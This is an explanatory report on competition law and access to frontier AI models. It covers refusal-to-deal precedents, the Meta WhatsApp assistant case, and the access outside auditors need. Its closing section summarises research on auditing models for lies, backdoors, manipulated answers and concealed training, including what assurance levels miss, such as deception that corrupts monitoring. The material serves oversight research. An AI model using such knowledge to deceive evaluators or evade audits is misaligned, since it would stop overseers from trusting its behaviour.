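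That exception applied in *Otter Tail* (1973). Otter Tail Power sold electricity to towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some of them wanted to set up their own local supply, it refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry other producers' power over its lines. The towns had no other practical connection, and the Court found that Otter Tail had used its control of the lines to keep them as retail customers.

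*Aspen Skiing* (1985) extended liability to a case where the rival could in principle carry on alone. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen and had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement, then refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full retail price. Skiers liked the joint ticket, and the company gave up sales without a convincing business reason. The Court upheld a verdict against the company.

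In *Trinko* (2004), the Court rejected a customer's antitrust claim that Verizon had filled rivals' orders late to drive their customers away. Telecoms legislation obliged Verizon to share its local telephone network. Verizon had never chosen to deal with these rivals, so its reluctance proved little about its motives. The Court described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability, and noted that it had never adopted an essential-facilities doctrine, though lower courts had.

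American law is narrower than EU law in several ways. A plaintiff generally needs to show a larger market share than an EU authority does. The plaintiff's case is strongest when a monopolist ended a profitable arrangement only to hurt a rival, so a newcomer that never had access starts at a disadvantage. The judges also doubted that courts could set prices and supervise supply, as an order to share would require.

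Courts in the two systems draw opposite conclusions from similar facts. In Europe, Slovak Telekom's duty to share under telecoms rules made the case against it easier. In *Trinko*, the US Supreme Court saw a regulator that could order sharing as a reason for antitrust courts to stay out. In *linkLine* (2009), it held that a company with no antitrust duty to supply a rival has no antitrust duty to supply it on good terms. Quillon's complaint about its usage limit would therefore probably fail in America.

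### Is a model API an open platform?

No court had ruled on this by the start of December 2026. A newcomer refused access to a frontier model could build its argument from *Android Auto* like this:

1. The laboratory is dominant in the supply of models.
2. It built its API for other companies to use, and many do.
3. It has refused the newcomer or cut it off.
4. The refusal can exclude, obstruct or delay a product that competes with the laboratory's own, and consumers would find that product more attractive with the model than without it.
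5. The laboratory has no justification based on security, integrity or technical impossibility.
6. The refusal is therefore an abuse, whether or not the newcomer could manage without the model.

The facts strongly support the claim that laboratories built their APIs for others. OpenAI began selling API access in 2020, more than two years before it launched ChatGPT. On Ibáñez Colomo's reading, opening an API for some uses is enough, so the claim would hold even if a laboratory had opened its API only to customers, never to rivals, and had always said so in its terms of service.

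There is more doubt about whether an API is a platform in the CJEU's sense. JuicePass needed Android Auto in order to appear on a screen that Google's software controlled. An API customer puts the answers it buys into a product it sells under its own name, so the API looks more like a raw material. Clifford Chance observes that the CJEU treated Android Auto as infrastructure, and might have found it harder to depart from established law if it had treated the case as a refusal to supply an input. An app that runs inside ChatGPT would be a closer match to JuicePass. The cases also differ in practice, because Google had to write a template once, whereas a laboratory uses compute for every answer. The newcomer would pay for that compute, but a shortage could give the laboratory a real reason for delay.

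Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen partners. On a broad reading of the case law, that opened the model to third parties, so a refused applicant would not have to prove that access was indispensable. Anthropic would have to justify the refusal on security grounds instead, and it would have a good case for a model that finds software flaws. *Bronner* still protects a laboratory that keeps a model entirely for itself. This gives a dominant laboratory some reason to hold back its best model, though the lost revenue would probably outweigh it.

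The product the newcomer wants to build also matters. A coding tool or an office assistant competes with products the big laboratories already sell, but a tool for predicting crop disease may not. The newcomer would then have to argue that the laboratory could offer something similar, which is easier to argue for a general-purpose model than for most products. Linklaters worried that the phrase "capable of being provided" could cover almost anything unless the owner must at least have plans to offer such a product.

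### The case for a strict standard

*General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* (Zapata Sevilla, 2024) makes the most direct argument against the newcomer. Zapata Sevilla expects AI models to become platforms that connect developers with users, and he expects concentration because few companies can afford to build the strongest ones. He still wants a strict test for requiring companies to share. He argues that large technology companies are competing to create new markets, and that easy access would reduce the reward for doing so. Critics reply that these companies have already earned enough from their monopolies to cover the investment. He answers that they also fail, as Microsoft did with Windows Phone and Google with Google Plus, and that profits from their successes have to cover those losses.

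Zapata Sevilla accepts that the indispensability requirement may be too rigid for digital markets, so he would relax it and focus on why the company refused. Drawing on *Aspen Skiing*, he would call a refusal abusive only if objective evidence showed that the only explanation for it was an aim to exclude competition. He also opposes new legislation on access to models, partly because the *Slovak Telekom* rule would then make refusals easier to attack.

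His argument about investment is sound, as the billion-dollar example shows, but a laboratory would rarely be liable under his test. It can almost always cite distillation, safety or a lack of capacity, and one plausible reason would be enough to defeat the claim. The article came out six months before *Android Auto*, in which the CJEU rejected the general approach he recommends for open platforms. If an API is an open platform, a laboratory would have to raise his points about investment as part of its justification or when the parties discuss the fee.

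### Does any laboratory dominate?

All of this assumes dominance. Zapata Sevilla acknowledges that he assumes it too, and thought it too early to say who had market power. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (Meyers and Bourreau, 2025) found a wide range of models, falling barriers to entry and plenty of investment in small developers, and concluded that the sector looked competitive even by traditional measures such as market shares. It also warned that smaller developers were coming to depend on large models, and that companies that were fairly open could become less so. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members of the researchers' think tank, CERRE, that supported the project, though the views are the researchers' own.

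This objection defeats most newcomers' claims. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models that do the job about equally well, none of them can ignore its customers, so none is dominant and Article 102 leaves each free to refuse access. Open-weight models add to the choice for less demanding work. Without dominance, the claim fails whether or not an API counts as a platform.

A newcomer could try to define the market more narrowly. Few companies offer models that are very good at finding software flaws, so one of them might dominate that field, although both OpenAI and Anthropic have such a model. The newcomer could also argue that it is locked in because its prompts and tests suit one model. Switching does take work, but a company that can do it in a month or two is not very dependent on its supplier.

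The position could change quickly. Stucke and Ezrachi describe how data and network effects tipped search, social media and online shopping towards one or two companies. Competition officials told them that their own agencies had missed or underestimated these effects. Model APIs have weaker network effects than social networks, since a business gains little directly when others buy from the same laboratory. But a laboratory that learns from more users, or owns the office software in which people use the model, could pull ahead in a similar way.

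Some national laws apply to companies that are not dominant. EU countries may set stricter rules than Article 102 for a single company's conduct, as Germany has. Section 19a of its competition act covers companies that the authority has found to be of "paramount significance" across markets, and a separate German rule protects businesses that depend on a particular supplier. For a newcomer tied to one laboratory's API, the rule on dependent businesses may be more useful than *Android Auto*.

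### The Cursor cutoff, condition by condition

The table applies each EU condition to OpenAI's decision to withdraw its models from the coding tool Cursor after SpaceX bought it, a decision OpenAI reversed in December 2026. No authority has examined the facts, so the last column gives a judgment based on what is public.

| Condition | The facts | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI is dominant | Rival laboratories sell similar models, and Anthropic offered Cursor more compute the same day | No |
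| OpenAI also competes in the second market | Its Codex tool competes with Cursor | Yes |
| OpenAI refused access | It withheld Astra for almost three months but never cut off the older models | In part |
| Access is indispensable (*Bronner*) | Cursor had other suppliers, and by its own count OpenAI's models carried about 5% of its traffic | No |
| The refusal would eliminate Cursor as a competitor (*Bronner*) | Cursor stayed in business with other models | No |
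| OpenAI built the API for others (*Android Auto*) | OpenAI sells it to many competing tools | Probably |
| The refusal could obstruct or delay a competing product (*Android Auto*) | Cursor could not offer a leading new model | Arguably |
| OpenAI has no justification | SpaceX's owner had admitted an earlier breach, but milder safeguards may have been enough | Disputed |

The complaint would have failed on dominance alone. If OpenAI had 70% of the market and its rivals were far behind, Cursor could have a serious case. According to Vandenborre, Frese and colleagues (2025), in *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms*, a dominant company that lets third parties in and later hinders particular ones is probably breaking the law. OpenAI would reply that it had never chosen to deal with SpaceX, and *Van den Bergh Foods* gives that argument some support. It would also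 cite the risk of distillation. A court could accept preventing distillation as a way of protecting OpenAI's investment, although distillation is not quite a threat to a platform's security or integrity. The December agreement, with its tighter limits on outputs, would then count against OpenAI.

In an American court, Cursor could cite *Aspen Skiing*, because OpenAI was ready to end a voluntary arrangement and lose the revenue. But OpenAI had a documented reason to distrust Cursor's new owner, and it still let developers use its models in Cursor through their own accounts, whereas the ski company refused to sell to its rival even at the retail price. A court would consider these points only if OpenAI had monopoly power.

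### Why an auditor seldom fits

An outside evaluator has the opposite problem. It can easily show that access is indispensable, since no other model can substitute for the one it wants to check. It might also show that the laboratory is dominant, if the market is defined as access to that model alone. But the doctrine protects competition in a second market, and most evaluators don't compete there. A university group that looks for dangerous behaviour in a model has no product that the laboratory wants to keep off the market. If the laboratory refuses the group access, the public may learn less about the model's safety, but competition law generally doesn't treat that as exclusion.

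Tarn Assurance, the invented auditor whose client was an insurer, has a slightly stronger case because it sells a service. But the laboratory doesn't sell audits, so it wouldn't win any of Tarn's customers by refusing it access. It may refuse because it fears a leak or an embarrassing finding. A laboratory that hires its own auditor is choosing a supplier, as a company does when it appoints an accountant, and the auditors it passes over have only lost a sale.

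### Could a new audit firm fit?

The best precedents concern repairs. Hugin, a Swedish maker of cash registers, stopped supplying spare parts to Liptons, an independent firm that serviced its machines. Hugin had a small share of the cash register market, but in 1979 the CJEU accepted that it was dominant in the parts that independent repairers needed for Hugin machines. The court still annulled the Commission's decision, because the conduct did not affect trade between member states. In a 1992 case about Kodak's copier parts, the US Supreme Court similarly held that a company without market power in machines could still have it in parts.

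An audit firm could argue that it needs access to a laboratory's model just as independent repairers needed spare parts from Hugin and Kodak. But Hugin and Kodak also had repair businesses of their own, which gave them a reason to shut out the independents. The firm's case would be strongest if a laboratory sold testing or certification to business customers, or owned a stake in a firm that did, and then refused access to a competitor. The competitor would need paying clients other than the laboratory, such as insurers or large customers, because otherwise there would be no market to shut it out of. If the laboratory already let other evaluators in, the firm could also rely on *Android Auto* to argue that the facility was open.

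A firm whose competitor got better access might also have a claim under Article 102, which forbids a dominant company to treat equivalent trading partners differently in a way that puts some at a competitive disadvantage. This applies even if the dominant company doesn't compete with any of them. The firm would have to show that it was equivalent to the evaluator the laboratory preferred, with the same security and skills. It would also have to show that it was a trading partner, which is easier if it had a contract with the laboratory than if the laboratory had refused it access.

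The laboratory could defend against either claim on security grounds, and for white-box access that defence would often be good. A court might then order access on the laboratory's premises, for a fee that a small firm or a charity could struggle to pay. Litigation would also take time. Enel asked Google for access in 2018 and won its final judgment in October 2025. Over a similar period, a laboratory would replace the model in question several times.

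## What happened when Meta shut rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp?

On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants use WhatsApp free of charge while it investigates whether Meta broke competition law by excluding them. The case differs from a laboratory cutting off its API because Meta controlled the route to customers rather than the model behind the product. But Meta refused access in several of the same ways. It withdrew access, offered it back for a fee, and then suspended the fee for a month when an order was close.

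Businesses connect their software to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business API, so that an airline can send a boarding pass or a shop can answer a question about sizes. Until October 2025 Meta's terms set no limit on general-purpose AI assistants, so their makers used the API too. Users saved an assistant's phone number as a contact and messaged it as they would a friend. More than 50 million people had used ChatGPT this way, according to OpenAI's *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025). Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke were also available on WhatsApp.

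### The ban, and the fee that replaced it

On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its terms to bar providers of AI technology, including general-purpose assistants, from the API starting 15 January 2026. A shop could still use another company's AI to answer its own customers, so the ban applied to companies whose product was the assistant itself. When it took effect, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot had to leave WhatsApp, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. Meta AI, the assistant built into the app, stayed.

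Italy's competition authority had been investigating Meta since July 2025 for putting Meta AI into WhatsApp without users asking for it. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, the authority widened the case on 25 November to cover the new terms and began proceedings for interim measures, which are orders that prevent irreparable harm before an investigation ends. It imposed them in December. Brazil's authority also acted before the Commission, which came third, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*.

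The Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December. Telegraph India's *European Union orders Meta to open WhatsApp to OpenAI* names two of the complainants, The Interaction Company of California, which makes Poke, and the French start-up Agentik. The third was a Spanish company. On 9 February 2026 the Commission sent Meta a statement of objections, which sets out its charges and gives the company a chance to reply. The Commission left Italy out because the Italian order already applied there, according to its *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026).

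On 4 March, Meta agreed to readmit the assistants to WhatsApp in Europe for a fee, which it charged from 11 March. It had already been charging in Italy since 16 February. On 15 April, the Commission responded with further objections, extended the case to Italy and announced that it intended to order Meta to give the assistants free access. A hearing followed on 5 May, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*.

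A week after the hearing, Meta suspended the fee for a month to open settlement talks. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, called this a good signal (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026, *Meta's fee pause for AI bots is 'good signal,' EU's Ribera says*). The Commission still ordered Meta to make access free, a few days before the month was up. Access was already free at that point, but nobody could build a business on a suspension that Meta could end in June.

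### Why a fee can work as a ban

Meta charged for each "non-template" message, meaning a reply the assistant composes rather than a standard notice from a business. The fee in Europe ranged from €0.0490 to €0.1323 depending on the country, according to both Çıtak (2026), in *Meta allows rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp in Europe for a fee*, and AI Productivity's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe and Brazil*. The Italian rate was about €0.0572, according to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation*.

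A user who gets 20 answers a day receives 600 in a 30-day month. If the assistant sends each answer as one message, the monthly fee is 600 times the per-message rate. The fee is higher if answers are split, because Meta charges for each message. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that replies to one prompt with three messages and incurs three charges.

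| Rate per message | Monthly fee, one message per answer | Monthly fee, three messages per answer |
|---|---|---|
| €0.0490 (lowest) | €29.40 | €88.20 |
| €0.0572 (Italy) | €34.32 | €102.96 |
| €0.1323 (highest) | €79.38 | €238.14 |

Suppose the assistant's maker charges €20 a month for a subscription. Even if every answer were a single message, that would cover about 13 answers a day at the lowest rate and 5 at the highest, with nothing left to pay for running the model. Most people use such assistants without paying. If one user in twenty subscribed, the maker would earn an average of €1 a month per user, enough for 20 messages at the lowest rate, which is how many the user in the example uses in a day.

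Twenty answers a day is heavy use, but even a user who gets two a day would cost the maker between €2.94 and €7.94 a month, several times the average income per user. A start-up with 10,000 such users would owe Meta between €29,400 and €79,380 a month. This is constructive refusal, because the maker is free to return to WhatsApp but would lose money on nearly every user.

The Commission did not publish a calculation like this when it announced the order. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) said only that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. Chan (2026) noted in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that she gave no further details that day.

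Meta still charges rival assistants in Brazil, where AI Productivity reported a rate of 6.25 cents a message from 11 March. According to Meta's guide to the new charges (Meta, 2026), an ordinary Brazilian business now pays the same for a reply as for a routine notice, which Meta priced at 0.68 cents in July. The maker of a general-purpose assistant therefore pays about nine times as much as an ordinary business to deliver one message. Meta estimates that a business will typically pay four to five cents for a message from Meta's own Business Agent, including the AI, so a rival assistant's maker pays more for delivery alone.

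The comparison isn't exact, since the Business Agent answers a company's customers and is not a general-purpose assistant. But a charge per message already rises with traffic, so heavier use doesn't explain why each message costs more, even if assistants generate far more traffic than customers' questions to a shop, as Meta might say.

### The two conditions for an emergency order

Regulation 1/2003, which governs how the Commission enforces competition law, allows it to order interim measures on two conditions. The Commission must find an infringement "at first sight", which requires less proof than a final decision. It must also find an urgent need to act because of a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. This second condition concerns the market as a whole, so one complainant's financial losses aren't enough.

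**An infringement at first sight.** According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta appears to have been dominant in consumer communication apps since at least January 2023 across the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The law firm Steptoe explains that this finding rests on WhatsApp's large user base and on network effects, which make an app more useful as more of one's contacts join it. The Commission classed the ban as a refusal of access to infrastructure that Meta had developed for others and had previously opened to them. That wording follows *Android Auto*, under which an authority need not prove that such access is indispensable. The Commission found the March fee equivalent in practice to the ban, and Ribera said that Meta had given no convincing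 justification for either policy.

**Urgent and irreparable harm.** The Commission's case depended on timing, because the market for AI assistants is growing quickly and small companies can still challenge large ones. Ribera feared that the market might "tip" towards one company before the investigation ended, as other digital markets had. An assistant that gains users early also collects data and builds habits among those users, which are hard for a later rival to match. A court could award Poke's maker damages for lost income years later, but it couldn't bring back users who had got used to Meta AI in the meantime.

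The order gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. It lasts until the Commission reaches a final decision, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

This was only the second such order under the 2003 rules, after one in 2019 against the chip company Broadcom. Under the older rules the Commission had made a similar order in 2001 against the drug-data company IMS Health, but a court suspended it within months and the Commission later withdrew it. That defeat probably discouraged further attempts, according to Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026). The researcher Carla Farinhas argues in Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures* that the Commission also became slower to intervene early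 because the 2003 rules arrived as competition law was turning towards detailed economic proof of effects.

### Meta's objections

Meta has complained most about the price. It said the Commission was letting OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, and called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". Large companies benefit from the order, and OpenAI could surely afford a fee. But the named complainants were much smaller, and a fee that OpenAI can absorb may put a start-up out of business.

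Meta's claim that others were paying was also misleading in June. Businesses paid for marketing messages and some other notices, but since November 2024 Meta had not charged anyone for ordinary replies to users, which are what an assistant sends. The claim became more accurate on 1 October 2026, when Meta began charging businesses for replies. Assistants in the EEA, including OpenAI's, still pay nothing under the order.

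The Commission will have to address this difference if the order lasts until 2029. *Android Auto* allows a platform's owner to charge a fee, so a final decision doesn't have to make access permanently free. Meta could, for example, propose charging assistants the same rates it charges hotels.

Meta also argued that the assistants strained its systems. The Commission rejected this in its full decision, published on 20 October 2026, according to the summary in MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The terms of the ban make the argument hard to accept. Meta excluded companies by the kind of product they offered, however few messages they sent. A limit on message volume would have dealt with the load directly. Meta also continued to let businesses answer customers with other companies' AI, and in the summer of 2026 it launched its own AI agent for the same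 purpose.

According to Telegraph India, Meta has also pointed out that people can reach AI assistants through app stores, operating systems, devices, websites and partnerships. This is a stronger argument, since ChatGPT survived without WhatsApp. The Commission rejected Meta's claim that access was unnecessary, but Steptoe still expects the main case to depend on whether access is indispensable or just attractive. That is hard to reconcile with *Android Auto*, but if the EU courts do consider how much rivals need WhatsApp, the small assistants will be better evidence for the Commission than ChatGPT.

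The market definition is also open to doubt. Many Europeans have several messaging apps on their phones, and installing another is free, so WhatsApp may be less powerful than its size suggests. The Commission points to network effects in response. A parent who installs Signal still needs WhatsApp if their child's football team keeps its group there.

A harder objection to answer is that Meta doesn't appear to lead in the second market, AI assistants, where it competes with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. If that market tips, it may well tip towards another company. Meta could still have committed an abuse, since Article 102 doesn't require a company to dominate the market in which it harms its rivals. But the objection weakens the claim that the harm would be irreparable, and it is probably Meta's best argument against the urgency of the order.

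### Since the order

OpenAI brought ChatGPT back to WhatsApp on 13 July, almost six months after it left. The Decoder reported that users in the EEA can message it without an account, and that it handles text, images and voice messages. OpenAI had not returned during the free month in May, which suggests that it wanted more than a temporary pause before rebuilding the service.

The ban largely remains elsewhere. According to Meta's developer page, the company permits general-purpose assistants only where the law requires it to. The page lists the EEA countries, Brazil, and Türkiye, where access has been free since 15 October 2026. An assistant's maker can therefore serve a customer with a German number but not one with a British number. A newcomer that wants customers worldwide still needs another way to reach most of them.

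Meta filed its appeal at the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The case will test how freely the Commission can use interim measures, Ferrari and Hirst (2026) observed in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*. The court had not announced a ruling by the start of December 2026. Meta will probably rely on *IMS Health*, in which the judges found the legal case seriously doubtful and the harm reparable. But the 2001 order forced IMS Health to license something it wanted to keep to itself, whereas the 2026 order returned Meta to terms it had chosen. If Meta wins, it can bring back the fee and will mainly have lost income.

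### Why the Digital Markets Act did not fit

Meta is already a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which has its own provision for interim measures. But the Commission can use it only if the company appears to have broken one of the duties listed in the Act, and Steptoe found none that suited the case. The closest is Article 7, which obliges a gatekeeper to let users of its messaging service exchange messages with users of rival services. It doesn't cover AI assistants that use the Business API, because they aren't rival messaging services.

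Competition law has no such list, so the Commission could apply it to conduct that nobody had foreseen when the DMA was drafted. But the Commission had to show dominance and abuse, at least at first sight, whereas the DMA's duties apply to a gatekeeper without any proof of harm.

### Would the reasoning reach a model API?

The reasoning about price would apply easily to model APIs. Suppose a dominant laboratory charged an invented start-up, Quillon, €0.10 for each tenant's letter its software handled, and sold its own office assistant with unlimited letters for €15 a month. To serve a housing association with 600 letters a month, Quillon would pay €60 in fees alone. However good its software was, it could not match the laboratory's price without losing money, even though the laboratory could truthfully say that its API was open to everyone.

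Proving dominance would again be the obstacle, because switching to another AI laboratory is much easier than persuading all one's contacts to leave WhatsApp. A laboratory's usual reasons for refusing access, such as concern about distillation, would also need a more careful answer than Meta's complaint about the load on its systems.

An order to restore the old terms would also help less with access to a laboratory's models. Ribera could argue that Meta only had to let the assistants back in. The same argument would work for a customer that a laboratory had cut off, but not for a newcomer it had never supplied. Even for the former customer, the old terms might cover only the old models. Restoring Cursor's old terms, for example, would not clearly have included Astra, the model it most wanted. The customer would also still have to pay, since the laboratory already charged for access.

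Speed would matter more to a small company than any of this. The Commission took 187 days from opening its investigation to issuing the order, more than twice the 76 days' notice that OpenAI gave Cursor. Italy's authority already had an open case against Meta, and it imposed interim measures at most a little over a month after widening that case. A newcomer facing a cutoff in Europe might therefore do better to complain first to a national authority, particularly in a country such as France, where, according to Houthoff, interim measures are more common.

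## How much access does an audit need?

When the European Commission ordered Meta to readmit rival assistants to WhatsApp, it could describe the access they needed in a sentence because they had used it before. An auditor's needs are harder to describe because they depend on the claim being checked. An auditor can check some claims about a model with an ordinary account and a long list of questions, but checking others may take months inside the company. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the word.

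### What an auditor may ask for

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box describe how far an auditor can see into a model. They leave out which version of the model the auditor sees, and what it learns about the company. An auditor may need any of these as well:

- **Unfiltered versions.** Laboratories train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some questions and answers. If such a model won't explain how to make a poison, a tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are hiding it. A "helpful-only" version, which has had no training to refuse, gives a clearer answer.
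- **Checkpoints**, which are copies of the model saved at different points during training.
- **The chain of thought**, which is the text a model writes as it works through a problem. Ordinary users may see only a summary of it.
- **Logs and documents**, such as records of tests, incidents, compute use and release decisions.
- **Staff** who can explain how the company makes decisions in practice.
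- **Time, queries and compute** to run the tests and repeat those that fail.

The number of queries can matter as much as the kind of access. Tarn Assurance, the invented auditor, wants to check that a model refuses 99% of requests for malicious software. If the true rate is 99%, a sample of 500 requests will normally give a result within about 0.9 percentage points of it, which is too rough to tell 99% from 98.5%. With 5,000 requests, the margin shrinks to about 0.3 points.

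Rare behaviour is harder to find. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, an auditor that holds 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. An account's usage limit can therefore determine what an audit finds, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have generous limits.

### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) groups many of these items into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before it. The levels are meant for tests of whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack.

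| Level | Access to the model | Information from the laboratory | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, including to checkpoints and helpful-only versions; chain of thought; filters on or off | Main topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, how the safeguards work, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
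| AL2 | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | Methods behind internal tests, settings and connected tools | At least 20 working days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Activations, which evaluators can read and change; the filters themselves | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the result |

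The levels' main advance is to separate access to the model from information about it and from time. A laboratory might offer plenty of one and little of another, such as white-box access for only three days, which would barely give an evaluator time to set up its tools. "Black-box" access can also mean much more than an ordinary account, since AL1 includes model versions that no customer can buy.

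Charnock and colleagues believe that AL2 is clearly feasible for the leading companies. They based the levels on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts, so the levels describe what is possible and customary, not how many more problems an evaluator would find at AL2 than at AL1.

The researchers also say that the different kinds of access do not appear to replace one another. For example, they think a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, would be very hard to find through queries alone, even for an evaluator with the full training data. But they accept that word probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline, because with them an evaluator needs fewer samples for a precise result.

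### Four levels of confidence

Brundage and colleagues start by asking how far the public can rely on an audit's conclusion, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table shows their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
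| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Careless safety work, cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed models, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating |

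The similar abbreviations are easy to confuse. An access level describes what an evaluator receives, while an assurance level describes what the evaluator can conclude. The levels don't match one to one. An AAL-1 audit already includes the raw scores behind a model's choice of words, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access.

The assurance levels show why an auditor may need access to more than the model. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for an audit that draws the wrong conclusion about a company from accurate findings about one part of it. An auditor might test a well-behaved flagship model while the company runs a riskier one internally. The company might loosen a filter a week after the audit. A model that is safe in a chat window might cause harm once it controls other software, and a company with a secure API might store its weights carelessly.

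More queries would not prevent most of these errors. An auditor can't query a model they don't know exists, so to look for undisclosed training they need records of how the company used its chips, which they can compare with the training runs the company has declared. Staff interviews can also reveal gaps between policy and practice, such as managers skipping a required safety review when a launch is late.

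In January 2026, the higher levels were still largely plans. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and recommended it for all frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily and soon.

### Can more queries make up for less access?

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how far one resource can replace another, using artificial audits in which the researchers controlled every resource. A small neural network, called a probe, acts as the auditor. It receives whatever the chosen level of access reveals and is trained on labelled examples to give the right verdict. The researchers then test it on new cases.

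They vary three resources:

- **Access** starts with the model's answer alone. The next step adds the score or word probabilities behind the answer, and later steps add the model's hidden layers one at a time. These are the stages of calculation between question and answer, and the researchers open them from the output end inwards.
- **Data** is the number of queries, or of recorded exchanges with the model.
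- **Compute** is the size of the probe, counted in parameters, the numbers it adjusts as it learns. This is narrower than the word's usual meaning.

For each combination they trained probes 64 times, with different random starting points and samples. They did this for three kinds of audit.

| | Fairness gaps | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's response to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
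| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 exchanges per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

A classifier here is a model that sorts cases into two classes, such as "approve" and "reject". The researchers trained all the small classifiers on synthetic data, and varied the training so that some were much less fair than others. The language models have between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters.

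**Fairness gaps.** If a lending model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the gap is 0.15, and an error of 0.10 in estimating it could make it look like 0.05. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters, while seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. It makes sense that extra queries matter more than extra access, because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, and anyone who can query the model can see those answers.

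A dishonest developer could pass a fairness audit by answering the auditor's question about one applicant with the model's response to another. The researchers made these swaps hard to spot by choosing the most similar applicant for whom the model gave the opposite verdict with about the same confidence.

The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the verdicts stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. On average, the score behind the verdict added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data helped little.

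Access was decisive here, but those gains yield an average of only about 0.69, a poor basis for accusing a company of fraud. The average includes probes with very little data, so a well-equipped auditor would do better. The experiment also left out a simpler check. If the model is already on sale, an auditor can buy access under another name and ask the same questions. For an unreleased model, this check depends on what the developer provides.

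**Lies.** The researchers used exchanges from Liars' Bench, a public collection of language models' replies labelled as honest or as lies. Each model had judged whether about 450 statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

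Giving the probe access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised its AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 exchanges to 3,000 added about 0.17 without access to any hidden layers and about 0.06 with it. With the most data, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access added 0.21 on Mistral but only 0.08 on Gemma, so a rule based on tests of one model could require too much or too little access for another.

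### Reading the exchange rate

Goyal and colleagues plot their results as level curves, each joining combinations of resources that give the same quality of audit. Where a curve slopes, an auditor can trade some of one resource for more of another and keep the same audit quality, and the slope is the exchange rate. Where a curve runs parallel to an axis, more of the resource on that axis makes no difference.

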